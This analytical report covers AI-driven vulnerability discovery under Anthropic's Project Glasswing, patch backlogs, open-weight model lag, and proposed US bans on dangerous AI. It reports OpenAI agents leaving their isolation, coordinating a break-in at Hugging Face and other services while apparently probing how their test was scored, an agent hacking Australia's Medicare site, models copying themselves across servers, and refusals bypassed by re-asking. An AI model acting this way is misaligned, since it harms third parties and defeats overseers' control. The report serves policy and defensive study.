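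## Project Glasswing and giving defenders the strongest AI first

Internet providers and update services can deliver a repair only after someone has written it. Until then, the outcome depends on who finds the flaw first, and AI has made finding flaws much easier for everyone. Some people expect defenders to gain more from this than attackers, a view known as defence-dominance. Critics object that this assumes defenders will have the AI first. Since April 2026, Anthropic has tried to make that happen by giving selected organisations early use of a model it was unwilling to release publicly.

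### Why better AI might favour defenders

The argument that AI will favour defenders over attackers starts from the advantages of owning the software. A company can look for flaws in its source code, the text its programmers write, while an outsider usually has only the finished product to probe. The company can also search before release, when flaws have not yet put anyone at risk. One repair stops every attacker from using that flaw against customers who install it. If searching becomes cheap enough, the company can find nearly all the flaws, and an attacker who runs the same search later will find little.

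Each step can fail. Much of the software that runs the internet is open source, so anyone can read the code and its owners have no advantage in seeing it. Searching for flaws before release doesn't protect old programs already in use, and a repair protects only the people who install it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a more cautious argument in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wrote that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that people should deliberately speed up those that help defence. He called this d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and cyber defence was one of his main examples. His argument implies that defenders may lose if nobody works on their side of the problem.

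Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out when more searching helps each side. In their model a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. A flaw becomes a zero-day if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't. For A and D up to N, the expected number of zero-days is:

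zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero-days, because the two sides have rarely found the same flaw. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More searching therefore helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a thinly spread army leaves gaps but a large enough one can cover the whole front.

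In the model, better search tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so AI would help attackers first and defenders later. Defenders would gain a lasting advantage only if they could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe added that different automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders because each flaw they found and fixed would be more likely to be one an attacker was about to find.

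The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch and owners have to install it. If only a share f of the defender's discoveries get that far, the formula becomes:

zero-days = A × (1 − f × D/N)

Suppose both sides search equally hard and defenders repair a fraction f of the vulnerabilities they find. The number attackers can use then peaks when each side has found N/(2f), where N is the total number of vulnerabilities. (Strictly, some of those attackers can use would be n-days, which defenders already know about.) If f is less than a half, N/(2f) is greater than N, so attackers never reach the peak and better tools keep helping them, however good the tools become.

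Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay that the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls too quickly for anyone to stop that ability from spreading. But defenders have some time between its first appearance at a leading company and its arrival everywhere else. Toner called this interval an adaptation buffer and advised using it to prepare.

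### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its attempt to give defenders the strongest AI first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers had already patched both.

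Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, which had to meet its security criteria, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026).

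On 6 October Anthropic replaced this single list with three levels of access, all of which include a newer Mythos model. Todd describes the terms in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own or a client's systems. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic and the US government review applicants together. The original Glasswing members moved into this level.

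Anthropic tested how much each access level blocks by asking its models to carry out simulated multi-stage attacks. With the ordinary public model, it blocked every attempt at the first request. Under Defense Access it blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access it blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same as with no safeguards. The protection at that level therefore comes almost entirely from checking who the customer is.

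OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak, which gave security staff access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, The Hacker News (2026) reported in May. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. But OpenAI also began releasing to ordinary customers a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's safeguard in April was a list of approved customers, whereas OpenAI's refusals have to hold up against everyone who uses the model. Refusals let more people benefit from the model's other abilities, but they also give attackers a safeguard to test.

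### What Mythos found, and what got fixed

The partners found flaws much faster than before. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

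By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from only 33 organisations and that the work had produced more than 9,300 patches. That would be about 7% of the flaws, but the true share is probably higher, because fewer than half of the organisations that answered Anthropic's survey said how many they had patched.

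Anthropic publishes fuller records of its scans of open-source software. The May figures here come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). A candidate is any possible flaw the model flags, before anyone has checked it.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
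| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, the number of flaws reported grew by about 21 a day and the number patched by about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of those reports will turn out to be mistaken or trivial, so the real backlog is smaller.

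A widely repeated count of 217 fixes is much lower than 629. It comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, and Poireault (2026) reported it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity took the figure from Anthropic's public ledger, which includes only some of the findings and is updated in occasional batches. He had himself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. Measuring the fixes against all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to maintainers, because nobody had told them about thousands of those flaws.

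The ledger's duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the rise shows poor record-keeping or a model that reports one bug several times. Garrity also took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but it is weak evidence of that.

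His criticism of the claimed accuracy is stronger. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, and it doesn't cover findings that Anthropic sends out without human review. Since October Anthropic has offered maintainers OSS Scanner, a free service that sends them such findings. Thirty-four of its reports to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have become public. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor ones and had yet to judge the other nine. A service like this shifts the work of checking from Anthropic to maintainers, who were already short of time.

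Anthropic had acknowledged in May that people, not the model, were slowing repairs. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, not counting the many that were still unpatched.

How much a head start helps depends on the repair share f. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and defenders search first, finding 60. Attackers then search independently and also find 60. If the defenders had not searched, attackers would have 60 usable flaws. If the defenders repaired everything they found, attackers would have 24. If they repaired only 12%, attackers would have about 56, so the head start would have helped very little. The 12% should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, but it counts only written patches, which users still have to install.

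Companies that repair their own code do much better. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws itself, and Firefox normally updates itself, so most users didn't have to do anything. This puts Mozilla close to the ideal defender in the argument for defence-dominance, unlike a volunteer who maintains an open-source library for thousands of companies that are slow to install updates.

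Garrity found that attackers had so far exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring, but the count doesn't cover flaws that are still secret, and attackers had plenty of other flaws to choose from in 2026.

### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic has responded to the backlog partly by giving maintainers less time to fix flaws. It normally tells them about a flaw privately and publishes the details after a set period. From 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90 and other flaws after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, which Anthropic says is no longer true.

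Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days makes sense only if attackers won't find it in that time. If other models now find the same flaws, secrecy protects users for less time, and publication at least warns them. But publication also tells every attacker who hadn't found the flaw. Anthropic has still not publicly disclosed some serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, and it has given their maintainers 30 more days. Some of these flaws may still be unpatched when the details come out. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

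People argued after the Morris worm that publishing flaws gets them fixed, but this works only when somebody has time to fix them. Anthropic tries to attach a proposed patch to each report, which helps more than setting a deadline.

### How long the head start lasts

Attackers can avoid a company's safeguards entirely by using an open-weight model once one is as good as the restricted model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026, estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up. The institute tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well.

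On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The institute also ran longer tests on simulated networks. One was a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute considered the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Overall, the results showed a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

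The open-weight models were also cheaper. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to stop the institute. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but complied when asked again.

Four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days. Defenders have to fit three jobs into that time:

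time left = lag − (finding + fixing + installing)

The table applies this to three kinds of software. It allows 30 days for finding flaws, since the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in about their first month. For fixing them, it uses either Anthropic's average of 14 days or the old deadline of 90 days. For installing the fixes, it uses either the two days that hosting companies needed to install the PHP patch or the 55 days that Verizon estimated organisations take to fix half of the flaws under attack.

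| Software | Find | Fix | Install | Left if the lag is 120 days | Left if the lag is 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosting company updates it for customers | 30 | 14 | 2 | 74 | 164 |
| Customers install the updates themselves | 30 | 14 | 55 | 21 | 111 |
| Volunteers need 90 days, then customers install | 30 | 90 | 55 | −55 | 35 |

In the last two rows, half the customers are still exposed when the 55 days are over. A television box that never receives updates never gets the patch, so a head start in patching does not help protect it.

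The head start is also useless if public models could already find the flaw, or if somebody steals the restricted model on the first day. Organisations that get access late have a shorter head start. New versions of software bring new flaws, so a defender who searches only once will lose the advantage even if every repair arrives on time.

The lag may be longer for large jumps in ability. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, so a lag of four to seven months would have brought an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, warned in June that open models could soon have abilities like those of Mythos. The institute cautioned that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos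 Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American government test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Its safeguards didn't stop it helping with attacks either.

A worm that carries its own model needs one much smaller than GLM-5.2. If small models catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, as Zhou and Freeman forecast, a worm's own model might be ten or eleven months behind the best models, provided general scores are a fair guide to hacking ability. That extra delay helps defenders less than it seems to, because an attacker can use a large model to find a flaw and write the exploit, then give the exploit to a worm whose small model only has to use it.

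### Could weaker models find the same flaws?

Some critics think Glasswing gave defenders no real head start, because small open models could already find the flaws that Anthropic showed off. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier doesn't go quite that far, but he flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He offers no test to support this, and he reasonably complains that Anthropic publishes too little for others to check.

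Several facts support a weaker version of the claim, but none shows a small open model finding the flaws. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Wiz independently found the same PHP flaw. In June, VulnCheck went through Anthropic's ledger and noticed several flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. It also noticed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

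The surge in discoveries also began before Anthropic announced Mythos. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports that twenty large suppliers disclosed 2,363 high-severity flaws in July 2026, up from 433 a year earlier, and that the rise was already under way in February, two months before the announcement.

Mozilla's experience is the best evidence on the other side. Claude Opus 4.6, which performed about as well as GLM-5.2 on the institute's short tasks, found fewer than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox as Mythos Preview did. The models searched different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but those differences can't easily explain such a large gap. The gap suggests that an attacker using GLM-5.2 would have missed most of what Mozilla fixed.

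A fair test would give a small model a whole program with no hint of where the flaw is, then count the real flaws it finds and its false alarms. Recognising a flaw in a short passage that has already been picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. A published patch shows attackers where to look, so small models could be good enough for n-day attacks well before they can find zero-days.

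### Who is left out, and who gets in anyway

The first Glasswing partners were among the world's richest companies, while hospitals and town water companies had to wait. Since October, critical infrastructure operators of any size have been able to apply for Defense Access, as have small security firms and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer applications within days. But Defense Access opened 182 days after the launch partners got the model. If open-weight models are 120 to 210 days behind, a hospital that joined on the first day had at most 28 days before they caught up.

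A hospital doesn't write its own software, but it benefits from its suppliers' use of the model if those suppliers were partners and it installs their updates. Open-source projects have too few people to write and test repairs. In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Spent entirely on maintainers' time at $150,000 a year, the fund would pay for about 230 years of work, which would probably do more good than another 10,000 bug reports.

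Buterin wanted defences that don't depend on one authority deciding who deserves protection, but Glasswing does depend on that. The US government helps choose who receives Specialized Access, yet governments also collect zero-days for their own attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear site, which used four Windows zero-days. An agency with such a collection loses part of it when Microsoft repairs one of those flaws. Repairs protect against every government, including those with strong models of their own. The head start gives defenders no advantage over those governments in searching for flaws, but any patch that owners install before an attack still helps.

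Criminals can gain access to the model by stealing accounts from staff at partner organisations, and the trade in stolen AI accounts was already large in 2026. If each organisation had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Wider access therefore answers the complaint about small organisations but makes theft more likely. Anthropic requires login methods that resist phishing for Red Team Access and monitors members for misuse, so it could close a stolen account once it noticed the theft. It could not recall stolen weights, but partners use the model over the internet and never hold its weights, so a leak of the weights would have to come from Anthropic or the cloud companies that run the model for it.

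The next big jump in capability may not come from a company that restricts access. Closed models have always led in the institute's tests, but if an open-weight developer made the jump first and published its model, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. Early access is also voluntary, and a company racing a competitor may shorten it.

Even a developer that keeps a model private can let it loose by accident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the model that led the attack was still internal, so no outside defender could have used it to look for the vulnerabilities it exploited. Giving a few defenders access before the riskiest tests begin would help, as would running those tests on networks that can't reach anyone else's computers.

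## Bans aimed at AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves who may use a dangerous model and how carefully to test it. Supporters of bans want these decisions made by law, preferably before a company trains the model. Such a law would apply to known companies, whereas laws against computer worms usually apply to the author after the worm has spread.

### Proposals that name replication

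Some proposals treat self-copying as a "red line", a limit that no developer may cross whatever the benefits. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West, issued a statement in Beijing that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval or assistance". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists. Few other limits on AI have had support from leading researchers in both China and the West.

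*A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI's October 2024 plan, would halt work on superintelligence for twenty years. It would also ban AI that can break out of its environment, which would cover a model that copies itself onto computers it isn't supposed to use. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments for an international agreement "by the end of 2026". Its organisers gave self-replication without human authorisation as an example of what to prohibit.

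The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions self-copying but doesn't ban it. Recital 110 lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose models, but recitals only explain a law and create no duties. The binding articles require the makers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they presume that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can order a maker to withdraw a model, but this wouldn't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

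The Beijing wording concerns what an AI system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. By that standard, developers have already crossed the line. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, copied itself from server to server in the Palisade experiment. It would need no new ability to do the same without human approval, though a defender of the red line could say that humans approved in this case, because the researchers had told the model to copy itself.

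A ban on an ability also needs a test for it, and failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Suppose a regulator lets a company publish any model that fails to copy itself in 20 attempts. A model that succeeds 6% of the time, as one of the Qwen models did at the third machine in Palisade's chain, would have a 29% chance (0.94^20) of failing all 20. The regulator would need 49 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even 49 failures would apply only to the harness used in the test, and an attacker can write a better one after the model is public.

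### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They introduced it on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk dates the introduction to 3 September, but a press release from Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that its full text was not yet public.

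The definition of superintelligence became narrower in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The introduced bill covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

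The bill also covers AI short of superintelligence. It would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release.

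The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Sponsors and journalists have described traits that include speeding up AI research, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, hacking into computers and altering the system's own functions. The sponsors' summaries also list resisting shutdown. None of these accounts mentions self-copying, so the bill may not name it. A model that broke into computers to install itself would still fall under the hacking trait, but one that copied itself onto servers rented with a stolen card might not.

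*AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a House bill that names self-replication. The bill would fund research into detecting and preventing the behaviour, with a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it wouldn't ban anything.

People who break the Sanders-Casar law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison term could apply to certain company decision-makers and to unaffiliated individuals, and the department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet or disabled.

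The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Tom's Guide reported in the autumn that it was still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

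### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argued that the bill would make current AI illegal because of what future AI might do. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate such research and get around restrictions to hack into computers. If that is true, leading companies' models already have two of the six banned traits.

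The first trait is debatable. The evaluation group METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but points out that "greatly" doesn't qualify "automate". Hacking is less debatable, given what Mythos Preview can do.

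The sponsors might answer that the bill is meant to stop today's most advanced systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and the planned department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that companies could make some existing systems comply. But the ban on possession would extend well beyond the big companies. Thousands of people have downloaded open-weight models that can break into a badly protected server, and on Schlangen's reading each of those people would possess a prohibited system. Few prosecutors would pursue them all, so enforcement would depend heavily on whom the government chose to charge.

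Without an exemption for security work, a ban on hacking ability would also take tools away from American defenders, including the models that found the Firefox and PHP flaws, while criminals kept the open-weight models they already had. Bans and stronger defences conflict directly here, because the ability that makes a model dangerous to release also makes it useful for repairs.

The pause avoids this problem by using a number instead of a list of abilities, but the number misses small models. Training a model takes roughly six calculations per weight for every token of text:

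operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Alibaba reported that it trained Qwen3, an earlier generation, on 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.6-27B was trained on the same amount, its initial training took 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is a little over half the threshold, though later stages of training would add to it. The model that most reliably copied itself in Palisade's test could therefore fall outside the pause. Lowering the threshold would cover such models, along with many university projects and small companies.

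Casar now wants a narrower law. He told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, might win Republican support. Such a law could slow the arrival of more capable self-copying AI, but it wouldn't address copying itself, because a worm can spread around the world without improving its model.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

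The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of rules for developers, because nobody ordered it and the AI's developer is known. METR, which examined the episode, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Axios described the aim as finding answers to complete an assignment, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. MeriTalk reports that they also accessed four other public services.

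The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and so were still within their maker's reach, but the case shows how current computer-crime law might handle an AI that was not. The clause used against Morris requires a person who intentionally gains access without permission. OpenAI had started a security test, and no evidence has emerged that anyone there meant to enter Hugging Face. Letting the test continue after the first warning may have been careless, but carelessness does not meet the clause's requirement of intent.

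The Sanders-Casar bill would fill part of this gap because it punishes recklessness, which generally means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that somebody wanted the break-in, but they would still have to show that a particular manager understood the warning, and OpenAI's staff could reply that they had misread it.

The bill would also have applied earlier than any rule about publication. OpenAI had not released the model that led the attack, so a ban on publishing weights or selling access to dangerous models would not have applied to it. A ban on developing such a system, or a requirement for a government-approved test plan, could have prevented the breach. But companies often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. If a test result can prove that a company has committed a crime, the company has a reason to test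 less, which would seriously harm safety. Approving plans in advance avoids some of this problem, provided that companies are not punished for unexpected results they report promptly.

OpenAI was easy to identify once Hugging Face had spoken up, whereas Slammer's author remains unknown. The consequences for OpenAI came mostly through inquiries and the courts. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation, and a lawsuit followed in California. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the AI industry, but according to Axios that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Such cases fit civil courts better than criminal ones, since a negligence claim requires only that a company failed to take reasonable care.

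A second case shows the limits of one country's law. On 24 September, according to Global News, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked the website of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. It had accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI had reported the intrusion on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened, by emailing a government department's generic address. Albanese formed a task force to review how procedures deal with such incidents. He could complain directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but Australia has no say over how an American company runs its tests.

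### Are AI developers like worm authors?

The record of prosecuting worm authors is discouraging. Morris received probation, and criminals still reuse the Mirai code. Supporters of bans can fairly object that AI developers would be a different kind of offender. Worm authors were numerous and hidden, and a teenager with an ordinary computer could write Sasser, whereas training a frontier model takes far more resources.

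Reaching 10^25 operations would take roughly 7 million GPU-hours, or 2,900 H100 GPUs running for 100 days. This assumes that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in a long training run. At the rental prices Air and colleagues quoted, the computing would cost between $17 million and $28 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above this level by mid-2025, so a regulator could identify nearly all of the companies involved. The newest models need much more computing power, from chips that only a few companies make.

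Companies also have more to lose than a 20-year-old with a botnet. A threat to dissolve the business would worry investors as well as executives. Large training runs are hard to keep secret because they involve hundreds of employees. Microsoft's reward fund worked against Sasser's author because several people knew what he had done, and an AI company that broke the law would have many more potential informants. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer, have already publicly supported the Sanders-Casar bill.

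Evidence from the market for booters, websites that sell attacks, is also more encouraging for this kind of ban than for prosecuting authors. Collier and colleagues found that closing the main suppliers reduced attacks more reliably than sentencing individuals did. A charter system also targets suppliers, and there are far fewer AI laboratories than there were booters.

The comparison no longer holds once a developer publishes its weights. The people who can misuse the model are then as numerous and hard to find as worm authors were, and punishing the developer doesn't remove any copies. All the worms and replicators built in laboratories in 2026 used open-weight models, at least for the copies they installed. Those models would all still have been available if Congress had passed the bill on the day its sponsors introduced it.

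For future models, however, a ban could give defenders time that nothing else can. A worm is limited by the best model its author can get. If developers stopped publishing stronger ones, owners would have time to replace insecure devices and install patches while attackers' models stayed the same. That time would be very valuable because hardening is slow.

That argument holds only if nearly every capable developer stops. An American law would not bind Alibaba or Z.ai, the Chinese makers of Qwen and GLM-5.2. A pause only in the United States might even help attackers. The UK institute estimates that open-weight developers are four to seven months behind, and a pause could let them catch up, ending defenders' head start. They would probably advance more slowly without American models to learn from, but nobody knows by how much.

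Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement official US policy and would use export controls to pressure other countries. Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control during the Cold War, when rivals limited weapons they both feared. Large clusters of AI chips, like enrichment plants, are visible and hard to make, so inspectors could count them, but not copies of a finished model, which fits on a portable disk.

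Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that week produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and plans for a continuing dialogue, neither of which restricts what companies may build. Scientists from both countries had agreed on a rule about replication in the Beijing statement, but their governments had not adopted it.

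### What the companies promised

Companies once had stricter rules on replication than most governments do now. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, gave its highest risk rating to any model that could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little human help, and required OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it had reduced the risk. The April 2025 version moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The main categories still include cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so a model that spread by hacking would trigger the rules because of its hacking ability.

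Google DeepMind and Anthropic made similar changes. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had a warning level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision dropped that level and focused on models that accelerate AI research or might deceive their overseers. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, early signs of self-replication were a reason for stronger protection. In October 2024 the company made this a checkpoint that called for more testing.

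These changes are reasonable in that self-copying does limited damage unless the model can also hack, earn money or evade detection, so measuring those abilities separately may give a better warning. But a company that measured only hacking would have missed most of the Claude models' improvement in Palisade's test.

Sanders's office accused the companies of breaking their promises to stop when AI became too dangerous. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, but it had withdrawn that promise by the time the sponsors quoted it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's new policy no longer commits it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The claim that no company had taken meaningful steps is too strong, since OpenAI halted the model that led the Hugging Face attack and paused some other training for two weeks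 in August. But OpenAI decided on both measures after the breach and could end them at any time.

Casar argued that letting companies set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The companies' record supports him, but it doesn't show that a ban on superintelligence is the right rule. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

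### Papernot's alternative

Nicolas Papernot, whose team built the Toronto worm, has proposed rules that a government could adopt without first defining superintelligence. Developers would test dangerous models offline, an international body would set standards, and companies would have to report incidents.

Offline testing is the most direct answer to the Hugging Face breach. A model on a network with no outside connection can't attack servers outside it, however badly the test is configured. Some tests would be less realistic, because agents normally download software and look things up, and engineers would have to copy those resources onto the isolated network. For the most capable models, that inconvenience seems small compared with the harm of another breach. Offline testing would not stop a model that behaved well in testing from causing harm after release.

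An international body could set standards for what counts as offline, how many attempts a replication test needs and which test harness to use. Companies in countries that rejected a ban might still follow these standards, because customers and insurers could demand it. The body could not force a developer to comply, and governments would still have to decide the hardest question, whether a model's weights may be published.

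Some reporting rules already exist. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and applies only if the risk of catastrophe is materially greater. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach qualified.

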